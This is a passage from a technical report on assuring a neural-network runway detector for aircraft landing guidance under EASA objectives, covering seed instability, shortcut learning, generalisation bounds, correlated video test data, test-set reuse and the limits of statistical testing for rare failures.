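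Errors on the training set can be misleading. Valentin and colleagues trained one group of five networks from random weights and another from weights already trained on a large general collection of images. The two groups had almost the same mean error on the training set, at 1.7 and 1.6 pixels, but their mean errors on the test set were 7.4 and 4.4 pixels.

The training-set figures are still useful because a high mean error shows that the model has not learned even its own examples. EASA also asks the developer to check these errors for systematic ones, which may reveal faulty labels. For variance, though, it would make more sense to apply the acceptance level to the retraining results from LM-07. Neither the training-set figures nor the retraining results can detect a bias in the collection as a whole, such as the missing winter data in the earlier example.

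### Stability of the learning algorithm

LM-11 calls for an analysis of how much the trained model depends on details of the training. According to EASA, possible sources of instability include replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors, random starting weights, the optimisation method and the training settings. LM-12 covers how the finished model reacts to small changes in its input.

For the runway detector, a developer might train ten models with different random seeds, then one model for each airport with that airport left out of the training data, then several with a small share of the labels moved by a pixel or two. The developer should compare the models' outputs on each image as well as their average scores. Two detectors that each miss 2% of runways have the same average score, but they may miss the same images and never disagree about whether a runway is in view, or miss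 entirely different ones and disagree on 4% of images.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured both kinds of difference. Their networks sorted small photographs into ten classes with an accuracy of about 90%. They trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, holding the others fixed where they could:

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Images on which two networks disagree |
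|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Low-level software library only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Rounding differences in a software library thus had about as much effect as entirely different starting weights, because training amplifies tiny differences. When the researchers changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the changed and unchanged networks differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points after three passes through the data. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

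The 10.7% disagreement is much larger than the 0.26-point spread, but it is close to the networks' error rate. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites earlier work that found this to be the usual pattern. A reviewer can use it as a rough check. If retrained runway detectors disagree on far fewer images than they get wrong, they are making the same mistakes, which suggests that the cause is the data or the labels rather than chance.

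These results also affect what "reproducible" can mean in LM-07. Recording the random seed may not be enough to repeat a training run. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the number of passes one task needed to reach its target still varied widely when the seed was fixed. The library that Summers and Dinneen tested has a repeatable mode, which is about 15% slower. An exact repeat helps an investigator recreate the model, but it is no evidence of stability because it reproduces the same lucky or unlucky result every time.

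Only one frozen model flies, and testing that model is largely enough for images like those in the test set. Stability across retraining matters for images unlike them. If ten retrained detectors put the corners in ten different places in a certain kind of haze, the data do not determine the answer there, and a correct answer from the installed detector would be luck. Stability also matters for updates. If the developer corrects the labels at one airport and retrains, the new detector may behave differently at airports that have nothing to do with the correction, so the developer has to repeat all the tests.

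### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. These models may behave differently in other conditions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) identified this as a key reason models fail in real use. D'Amour and Heller, who co-wrote that paper, describe the experiments in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021).

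The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs. When the researchers added pixelation or motion blur, or altered contrast or brightness, accuracy on some tests varied between networks by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary photographs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs for a separate set of 50 ResNet-50 networks, so even a tenfold increase would mean a standard deviation of one percentage point. In the first study, a network's accuracy on one kind of altered photograph was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Larger networks, first trained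 on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the seed for the last stage of training changed.

In the case closest to an aircraft's, researchers trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The results depended on the random seed more than ordinary validation would have suggested. The same situation arises for a runway detector when an operator fits a new camera.

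Jordan later showed that much of the variation in test scores between seeds does not reflect differences in true accuracy. The experiment used 60,000 networks for each of four training lengths, again trained on small photographs in ten classes, with the 10,000 test images split into halves. After the longest training, the networks that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the second. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, which gives true accuracy a standard deviation of around 0.03 percentage points. A team that retrains until it gets a good test score therefore gains almost no true accuracy.

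This is consistent with the 2020 experiments, because Jordan's result holds for test images from the same distribution as those in use. Jordan found real differences between seeds when the test conditions differed from the training conditions or when training was unstable. For the runway detector, the seed may hardly matter at airports like those in the data but may matter a good deal with a new camera or in unfamiliar haze.

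Le and Cao found a much larger effect on a different property, robustness to small changes in the input. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, then ten more to recognise frost in images of Mars. For each network, they used software to try to prove, for each of 100 test images, that no change to the pixels below a set size would alter the answer. The digit networks had a mean accuracy of 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but at one size of change the software found proofs for an average of 54 images per network, with a standard deviation of 29. For the frost networks, the standard deviation of the number of proofs was at most 12.

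The contrast between the two spreads comes partly from the experiment's design. Le and Cao stopped each training run when it reached a fixed accuracy on the test set, which keeps the accuracies close together. They also limited each proof to five minutes, so the network may be stable on some of the unproved images. Even so, a standard deviation of 29 images out of 100 means that a robustness result for one network is almost no guide to the next network from the same process.

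It seems acceptable for a developer to train ten networks and install the most robust one if the developer confirms the choice on fresh images, since the evidence then concerns the network that will fly. Le and Cao call this practice unsound because it treats the seed as a setting to tune, but their own figures are less clear-cut. When they split the 100 images in half, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for frost, so choosing the best network would have worked for digits and might well have failed for frost.

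Differences between seeds also make it harder to show that a new version is an improvement. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation in a statistical comparison of medical imaging models and finds that more evidence is then needed to show that one model is better. Suppose that retraining the runway detector with another seed changes its miss rate with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.28 points. If a developer compares one run of each version, the miss rate must improve by at least 0.55 points to attribute the improvement to a new architecture at the usual 5% significance level, even if the test set is so large that sampling error is negligible.

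D'Amour and Heller recommend writing stress tests for each application and turning them into measurable criteria. For the detector, these tests might cover blur, a second camera and regions absent from the training data. Running them on several retrained models shows whether the process meets each criterion reliably or by luck. If it meets one only by luck, the remedy is more data or a new requirement, such as training on blurred images. Like the ODD parameters, stress tests cover only the differences someone has thought of.

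### Shortcuts

A network often gets good scores by using a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but may not elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Approach lights are a plausible example. They can extend up to 900 m before the runway and lead straight to its threshold. From 3,000 m away on a 3-degree approach, with the camera from the earlier examples, the lights cover about 19 pixels vertically, while a 1,500 m runway covers about 15. A network can lower its loss quickly by finding the lights and placing the corners where they end.

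Suppose 90% of the images show approach lights, and compare two detectors:

| Detector | Misses with lights | Misses without lights | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the runway surface and markings | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Uses the approach lights | 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.5% |

The two detectors have equal test scores, but at small airfields without approach lights the second misses seven times as many runways as the first. Scoring images with and without approach lights separately would show this difference, but only if someone recorded which runways have them. The example ODD does not include approach lights among its parameters. If every runway in the data has lights, no analysis of the test set can tell the two detectors apart.

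Retraining with different random seeds might reveal whether a detector relies on the lights. If some seeds produce detectors that do and others produce detectors that don't, they will disagree on images without lights, provided there are any. But if the shortcut is strong, every seed may produce a detector that relies on the lights. These detectors will agree with one another, so the stability analysis will give excellent results despite the shortcut.

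The most direct check is to change only the suspected feature. In a simulator that can switch the lights, the developer can generate the same approach with the lights on and off and measure how far the reported corners move. A shift of 0.2 pixels means the lights hardly matter. If the corners move by 10 pixels or the detector no longer finds the runway, the detector is using the lights as a shortcut, and the developer can add images without lights to the training set. A few real approaches with the lights off would show whether the simulator result holds.

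### What explanation methods can show

Someone can run that check only if they already suspect that the network relies on the lights. Explanation methods are meant to identify the features a network uses without such a guess. A common one produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output. This is too coarse for a distant runway, because the end of the lights and the threshold may be only a few pixels apart, and a bright patch covering both doesn't show which one the network uses.

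Valentin and colleagues looked inside their corner-finding network instead. Their method works as follows:

1. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each one by 384 numbers.
2. An algorithm finds 512 recurring patterns in these numbers, such that a sum of eight patterns comes close to the description of any patch.
3. The researchers count how often each pattern occurs in each of four image sources, a flight simulator and three providers of satellite imagery. They label the half with the most even rates "contentful" and the other half "stylistic".
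4. They score each pattern by how strongly it occurs on average, multiplied by the weight that the network's last layer gives it.

The idea is that a pattern common to all four sources probably reflects the runway scene, while one confined to a single source reflects how that source produces its images. In the examples shown, the contentful patterns respond to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon. These patterns accounted for 82% of the total score in the networks that started from pretrained weights, which seems to support the claim that the networks rely on the right features.

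But the networks that started from random weights scored 80%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the other networks' score, even though their mean test error was 7.4 pixels and the other networks' was 4.4. The researchers acknowledge that the score cannot explain this difference. So a high score does not identify the better network, and it is hard to see what threshold an authority could set.

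The score also depends on how often a pattern occurs. Patterns that occur often and evenly would receive a large share even if the last layer's weights were random, so the baseline for the 82% is the score with random weights, not 50%. A more serious problem for verification is that the method defines content as whatever is common to all four sources. If approach lights appeared in all of them, a pattern for approach lights would count as content, and a detector that relied only on those lights could score close to 100%. The method can detect reliance on the look of one simulator, which is a risk with synthetic images, but it would miss the shortcut in the table above.

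Valentin and colleagues also use the patterns to build a monitor that rejects an image when the network finds too little familiar structure in it. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor ranks them correctly 96% of the time, using only about 34 of the 512 patterns. But telling a runway from no runway is a fairly easy test. A harder one would use images of runways whose corners the network misplaces.

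For now, such methods are more useful for finding features that a network may wrongly rely on than for showing that it relies on none. If a strongly weighted pattern responds to approach lights, the developer knows to test the network with those lights switched off in the simulator. If no such pattern turns up, the developer should still run that test, because the lights may matter through some combination of patterns that nobody examined.

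## What a score on held-out data shows

After training, the developer runs the frozen detector on the test set and gets a score, such as a miss rate of 1%. The safety engineers need the miss rate in flight, which nobody can measure before the detector enters service. Statistics can connect the two rates, but only under conditions that runway video often doesn't meet.

### The generalisation gap

EASA distinguishes the in-sample error E_in, which is the model's average error on its training data, from the out-of-sample error E_out, which is its expected error in operation. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

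G = |E_out − E_in|

If the detector misses 0.5% of the runways in its training images and would miss 2% in operation, the gap is 1.5 percentage points. Objective LM-04 calls for a bound on this gap, which consists of a tolerance ε and a small probability δ such that

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

The probability refers to the choice of data. If many teams each drew a random data set of the same size and trained a model on it, the fraction of teams with a gap below ε would be more than 1 − δ. Objective LM-14 then requires the developer to check the bound against the test set.

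A small gap alone does not show that a detector performs well, since one that misses 30% of runways in both the training data and new data has a gap of zero. The safety assessment requires E_out, and the gap is only one way to estimate it.

### A bound from the complexity of the model

In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that a bound can come from the training data alone if the family of possible models is not too flexible. Their measure of flexibility, the VC dimension d, is the largest number of inputs that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper have a VC dimension of 3. A line can separate three points in all eight ways if they don't lie in a row, but no arrangement of four points allows all 16.

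The version in Issue 02 is

G < √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training examples and the logarithms are natural. The term d · log(2N/d) approximates the logarithm of the number of different ways in which the family can classify 2N examples. The more ways there are, the more easily one of them can fit the training labels by luck. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these bounds:

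| Training examples | d = 10 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.011 | 0.83 |
| 100 million | 0.0013 | 0.23 |
| 10 billion | 0.00015 | 0.031 |

For a very simple model, a million examples limit the gap to about one percentage point. The result is useless for a neural network, because a network's VC dimension tends to grow at least in proportion to its number of weights. A VC dimension of a million is modest for an image model, and limiting the gap to 0.01 would then take about 124 billion independent images. Accepting less confidence would not help, because log(1/δ) is only 3 at 95% confidence, while the other term is about 693,000 in the top row.

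Even these figures understate the bound. The standard limit on the number of classifications leads to d · (log(2N/d) + 1), but EASA's version omits the 1. Including it raises the bound for a million examples from 0.83 to 1.3, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

A bound this loose also makes LM-14 trivial to meet. With a bound of 0.83, a detector that missed no runways in training but 80% of them in testing would pass. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

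### Why large networks generalise anyway

The gap can be small even when its upper bound is loose, because the formula has to hold for every model in the family and for every possible relation between images and labels, including relations that no one would want to learn.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, gave photographs in ten classes random labels and trained standard image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but could do no better than chance on new photographs, a gap of about 0.9 between training and test accuracy. With the true labels, the same networks generalised well. The family of models and the number of examples were the same in both cases, so any valid bound on the gap that depends only on those two things must be about 0.9 or more in both. A useful bound must therefore also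 depend on the data or on the particular weights that training found.

Part of the explanation seems to be that real images have regularities and networks tend to learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. Researchers have not turned this into a dependable general theory. Some have tried to predict generalisation from the size of a network's weights, but the MLEAP Consortium reports that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose the network with the best score on such a measure could get the one that generalises worst.

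### A bound from an independent test set

EASA's interim answer is to obtain the bound during testing, where it need not depend on the model's complexity. This requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

Let zᵢ be 1 if the detector gets test image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let E_test be the average of these N values. The risk is that E_test comes out much lower than E_out by luck. For any positive number s,

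P(E_out − E_test ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · Πᵢ average of e^( s · (E_out − zᵢ) )

The product on the right is valid only if the test images are independent. Each of its N factors is at most e^(s²/8), because zᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives Hoeffding's inequality, which Pai used in a two-sided form:

P(E_out − E_test ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

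ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.012. If the detector misses 1% of the test images, the developer can state with that confidence that it will miss at most 2.2% in operation. The formula does not include the number of weights. ε is the same for a million-weight network as for a ten-line program, because both are evaluated as fixed functions with unknown error rates.

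Reducing the tolerance takes many more images than raising the confidence. With the same number of images, reducing δ from one in 20 to one in a million only raises the tolerance from 0.012 to 0.026. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million images.

The inequality gives an especially loose upper limit when errors are rare. For 100 misses in 10,000 images, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives an upper limit of about 1.2% instead of 2.2%. The inequality is also loose for errors measured in pixels. If a corner can be up to 1,000 pixels out, the tolerance on the average error is 1,000 times as large, or 12 pixels. A developer can avoid this by measuring the share of images in which a corner is more than two pixels out.

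The test bound concerns E_out − E_test, whereas EASA defines the gap from the training error. Adding the difference between the test and training errors to the test bound's tolerance therefore gives a limit on EASA's gap. If the training error is 0.5%, the test error is 2% and the tolerance is 1.2 points, the gap is limited to 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 points. But if the bound offered for LM-04 already comes from the test set, checking it against the same test set for LM-14 adds no independent evidence. LM-14 is more useful when the developer states in advance how large a gap to expect, because a larger gap then suggests overfitting or a difference between the data sets.

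Objective LM-09 requires the developer to pass the final test performance to the safety assessment. The safety engineers should receive the upper limit as well as the score, since a calculation based on 1% alone would leave out the uncertainty.

### Whether newer bounds compete

Some newer bounds replace the flexibility of the whole family with the simplicity of the trained network. EASA cites one such method, from *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (2018). The basic idea is that few networks have short descriptions. Suppose the developer fixes a coding scheme before training, and the trained network turns out to fit into b bits. At most 2ᵇ networks have a description of that length, and allowing for all of them gives

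ε = √( (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N) )

A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits. With a million training images, its bound is 3.3, which is meaningless. If the network could shrink to 100,000 bits without losing accuracy, the bound would be 0.19.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used a related method to obtain an informative bound on the error of a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The bound was about 16%, while the network actually got about 3% wrong. This was progress in theory, but a runway detector guaranteed only to miss no more than 16% of runways would be of little use.

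Issue 02 leaves room for developers to use sharper bounds in future, but the bounds would have to improve enormously to match a test set. With a million training images, the network would have to fit into about 430 bits, or 54 bytes, to give the tolerance of 0.012 that 10,000 test images provide. Some methods get much tighter bounds by setting aside part of the training data to evaluate the network, but that data then serves largely as a test set. For now, bounds from training data may help researchers understand generalisation, but the evidence for certification has to come from testing.

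### Test images from the wrong distribution

The test-set bound holds only if the test images are representative. It requires all samples to come independently from the same unchanging process, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe as the usual assumption in machine learning.

Suppose that 3% of operational images show something absent from the test set, such as runways beside solar farms, and that the detector fails on all of them. If it misses 1% of the rest, its miss rate in operation is 0.97 × 1% + 3%, or almost 4%. A test set of a million images would give a miss rate of about 1%, with a tolerance of 0.12 percentage points. Adding more images from the same source would reduce the tolerance but leave the estimate near 1%.

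Cima and colleagues call monitoring in operation an "essential prerequisite" for performance guarantees on unseen data, because it checks that the inputs still fit the distribution identified during development. If a monitor withdrew the guidance near solar farms, the test result would apply again, but the function would be unavailable there.

### Frames that repeat one another

Video breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose the test set contains m = 200 approaches of n = 500 frames each, or 100,000 frames. Errors on two frames from the same approach have a correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

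Var(E_test) = σ² / (mn) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance for a single frame. With ρ = 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1 + 499 × 0.2 = 100.8. The 100,000 frames are therefore worth only about 990 independent ones.

If the detector misses 1% of the frames, treating the frames as independent gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1.05% at 95% confidence. Including the correlation between frames raises the limit to about 1.5%. Both figures use a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable if a few approaches contain nearly all the misses.

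A developer can treat each approach as one test case, scored by its share of missed frames, to avoid assuming anything about how frames within an approach are correlated. Hoeffding's inequality still applies because each score lies between 0 and 1. The result is safe but very pessimistic, with a tolerance of 0.087 for 200 independent approaches, compared with 0.0039 for 100,000 independent frames.

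Recording more frames per approach hardly helps, because the effective number of frames cannot exceed m/ρ, which is 1,000 here. Ten well-separated frames per approach, with the same correlation, would give an effective number of about 710. The developer could label 2,000 frames instead of 100,000 and spend the savings on new approaches, since doubling the number of approaches doubles the effective number of frames. The developer would still need full video to measure runs of misses.

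A developer can easily estimate the correlation from how much scores vary between approaches. With a 1% miss rate, the standard deviation of these scores would be about 0.45 percentage points if frames were independent, and about 4.5 points if ρ = 0.2. If most approaches have no misses while a few have dozens, the developer should not report the result as if it came from 100,000 independent tests.

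Frames close together in time may also have more similar errors than frames far apart. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, calculate the "integrated autocorrelation time" of their network's errors. This quantity is

τ = 1 + 2 · (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

where rₖ is the correlation between errors k frames apart. Dividing the number of frames by τ gives the effective number. If the correlation is 0.9 for neighbouring frames and falls by a tenth with every further frame, τ is 19, and an approach of 500 frames is worth about 26. The earlier model, with a constant correlation of 0.2, makes the same approach worth only five. The difference arises because a low sun can affect a whole approach, whereas the effect of a passing shadow soon fades. An autocorrelation time measured around each approach's own average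 would miss the lasting effects.

Approaches to the same airport are not independent either. Suppose the 200 approaches cover 20 airports, ten each, and scores at the same airport have a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample shrinks by a further factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from about 990 frames to 270. The same correction applies to Pai's figure of 26,393 independent images of taxiway signs. If each encounter with a sign produced 12 images with a correlation of 0.2, the developer would need about 84,000 images.

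### How repeated testing wears out a test set

The test-set bound also assumes that the developer fixed the model before anyone looked at the test results. If the team tests M models and keeps the best, the bound has to hold for all M at once. The chance that it fails for at least one is at most M times the chance for a single model, so the tolerance becomes

ε = √( ln(M/δ) / (2N) )

When a team tests a model, corrects it and tests again, M has to include every model that the team might have built after each possible result. The table applies this to a test set of 10,000 independent images at 95% confidence:

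| How the team uses the test set | Possible models | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tested once | 1 | 0.012 |
| Up to ten models in turn; the team learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at a pass | 10 | 0.016 |
| 200 models, all fixed before the test | 200 | 0.020 |
| Ten models in turn; the team learns each exact score | about 10³⁶ | 0.066 |
| Two models in turn; the team learns which images the first got wrong | about 10³⁰¹⁰ | 0.59 |

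The second row has only ten possible models because a "fail" always leads to the same next step. In the fourth row, each score can take 10,001 values, and the tenth model may depend on all nine scores before it. These are worst cases that a real team will rarely meet, but they show that the amount of information the team receives matters more than the number of tests.

The last row corresponds to ordinary engineering, in which people look at the failures and fix them. Suppose the detector fails in 200 rare situations, each of which makes up one image in 10,000, so its true miss rate is 2%. A test set of 10,000 random images will contain about 126 of these situations and leave out the other 74. The team studies the failures, adds suitable training images and fixes all 126. The new detector makes no errors on the same test set, yet its true miss rate is 0.74%. On a fresh test set of the same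 size, no misses would put the miss rate below about 0.03% at 95% confidence.

The corrections were worthwhile because they removed nearly two thirds of the errors, but the test set has become part of the development data, which is the situation EASA warns about. The early guidance was unclear on this point. Cima and colleagues call the wording of the report that preceded theirs "somewhat misleading" and clarify that the cycle of training and validation must not involve the test set.

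Evidence from public benchmarks is more reassuring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered new test photographs for two datasets that researchers had used for years. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on one and 11 to 14 lower on the other. But improvements on the old photographs carried over to the new ones, so the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than overuse of the old test sets. The result suggests that repeatedly comparing models on the same test set inflates their scores less than the worst-case figures imply. It is weaker evidence about a team that corrects individual failures. It also shows that a small change in how people collect images can lower accuracy considerably.

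### Keeping a test valid

The most dependable remedy is to use a new test set after each round of corrections. Developers can prepare for this by dividing their test data in advance. No airport should appear in more than one part. With 30,000 independent images, a single test has a tolerance of 0.007. Three separate tests of 10,000 images each have a tolerance of 0.012, so allowing two more attempts raises the tolerance by half a percentage point. If the team intends to report whichever test gives a pass, it should also divide δ by three, which raises the tolerance to 0.014.

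Someone outside the development team can hold the test images and report only whether the detector passed. The table suggests that this loses little precision, but it conflicts with another purpose of the test. Cima and colleagues expect the evaluation to include an understanding of the failures, which is then used in the safety assessment. Engineers can hardly judge whether a miss is dangerous without seeing the image. It is sensible to record the result first and then release the failures for study. If anyone changes the model because of those failures, that test set should move to the development data. If nobody changes the model, the result remains valid.

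*The Reusable Holdout* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, proposes a compromise in which software controls the team's access to the held-out data. For each model, the software compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which the team already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the team can't work out the exact held-out score by making many small changes to the model. The software stops answering after it has given a set number of answers based on the held-out data.

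The method suits a team that wants to compare many versions without making its held-out data less reliable through reuse, but it is less suitable for the final test of a runway detector. Its guarantees require large samples, and correlated video may provide an effective sample size of only a few hundred. The noise also adds uncertainty to an error rate that has to be small. A developer could use the method with the validation set, where most of the repeated comparisons take place, and keep a separate test set for a single final evaluation.

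### The Daedalean studies

Much of the European guidance on these questions grew out of EASA's work with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight systems. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its example. It introduced the W-shaped process and examined theoretical guarantees of a network's performance on new data. EASA's conclusion that bounds are loose for large networks comes from this project. When EASA released the findings, it called them a first major step in defining learning assurance.

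A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, changed the example to detecting other aircraft in camera images. It dealt mainly with running neural networks on aircraft hardware, explaining their outputs and including the networks in a safety assessment. According to Cima and colleagues, the two projects together investigated every step of the W.

The FAA then worked with the company from September 2020 to September 2021 on a landing system for light aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues at Daedalean considered using the system to assist a pilot and to land with full autonomy. They followed the W-shaped process and analysed the network's errors on recorded data. From the mean and variance of the errors on the data used in development, they derived guarantees for new data. They separately examined how errors persisted from frame to frame. They describe their safety analysis as limited in scope.

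In March 2021 the team flew the system in Florida on an experimental Cessna 182, with FAA researchers present. The two flights included standard landings and robustness tests. The executive summary gives a total of eighteen approaches, but the appendix has plots for twenty, eleven from one flight and nine from the other. The lighting on the second flight was difficult for the camera, which had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of five milliseconds, and its images were darker than the scene appeared to people on board. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system "performed well and failure cases were well understood". According to a company press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system identified runways both in and outside its training data.

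Eighteen approaches are far too few to establish a failure rate. Even if all of them had been drawn at random and had gone perfectly, Hoeffding's inequality would only bound the failure rate at about 29% per approach. They were not random, since they all took place in one state within one month and included deliberately difficult cases. The flights were valuable because they tested the whole system with its real camera on runways the network had not seen. They could reveal faults that a test on stored images would miss, such as the dark pictures on the second flight, but any numerical guarantee had to come from the much larger recorded data sets and the assumptions behind them.

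## How rare a failure testing can rule out

A test set of ordinary size can measure a miss rate of 1%. Safety targets are much lower, from 10⁻³ per flight hour for minor failures down to 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. At the lower rates, a test will usually end without a failure, and the developer then has to work out which failure rates that result can rule out.

### Tests without failures

Suppose the runway guidance fails on a share p of approaches. The chance that n independent approaches all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out every value of p for which a flawless test would have had a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper limit:

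p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3. The Daedalean team reported 18 approaches in Florida. If 18 approaches were all flawless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 15%. With 300 flawless approaches, it would be 1%.

For a failure that can happen at any moment, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), so the limit is 3/T. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.74/T, the solution of e^(−λT) · (1 + λT) = 0.05. The table shows the hours of testing for each target:

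| Target per flight hour | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 hours (4 months) | 4,700 hours (6½ months) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 474,000 hours (54 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 47 million hours (5,400 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours (541,000 years) |

A team that sees one failure in 300,000 hours can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and needs another 174,000 hours without failure to bring that bound down to 10⁻⁵. The hours can be added together only if nobody changes the detector. If the team retrains it to correct the failure, the new weights make it a different function, and strictly the count restarts from zero.

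The detector also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A detector that fails at exactly the target rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 58 times lower than the target.

Testing a function that works only during landing is easier than it looks when failures are counted per flight hour. If flights last two hours and end in one approach, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. The developer then needs 150,000 approaches without a failure, or 2,500 hours of video at one minute per approach. A large programme could collect that much, but the approaches must be independent, which rules out counting repeated visits to the same airports as separate evidence.

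### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Two papers published in 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the lowest of these rates for any complex software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for one copy to fail, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once.

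Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first correction and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

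*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, its estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less.

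Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion, t hours without failure imply an even chance of surviving another t hours. Establishing an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. A developer's good record adds little. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, the estimated chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

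They do not consider the targets absurd. If a critical system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of seeing that system fail over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Most of this applies to learned functions, because the arithmetic treats the function as a black box. Reliability growth modelling is even less useful for them, because a detector's failure history is weak evidence about how it will perform after retraining. The record of earlier projects is also very short.

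The argument is weaker for errors on single frames, because these are common enough to count. A developer can measure their rate and compare it with a limit derived from the system's safety target, like the one Pai derives for taxiway signs. But the limit depends on an assumption about how errors combine within an encounter, and checking that assumption requires observing failures of whole encounters, which are again rare.

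### The comparison with conventional software

Nobody demonstrates a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for conventional software either. DO-178C sets no failure rates, and authorities accept software on evidence about how the developer specified, reviewed and tested it. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach, which they paraphrased as asking for a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

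Some defenders of the practice later argued that if the proof is infeasible, regulators are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) answer in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good practice does not guarantee an extremely reliable product, and that industry has collected little hard evidence of how much such practice helps.

The reply does not work for a learned function. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, so it supports the belief that a program has none, but does not directly support a claim that the program fails at a particular low rate. A reviewer could reasonably come to believe that the landing-gear warning in the first section is perfect. But a detector known to miss 1% of frames is not perfect, so its developer has to show how often it fails.

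Pai therefore expects authorities to require failure-probability targets for learned components, in addition to assurance levels. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly concludes from work on self-driving cars that evidence from operation becomes more important because machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance.

### Combining tests with prior evidence

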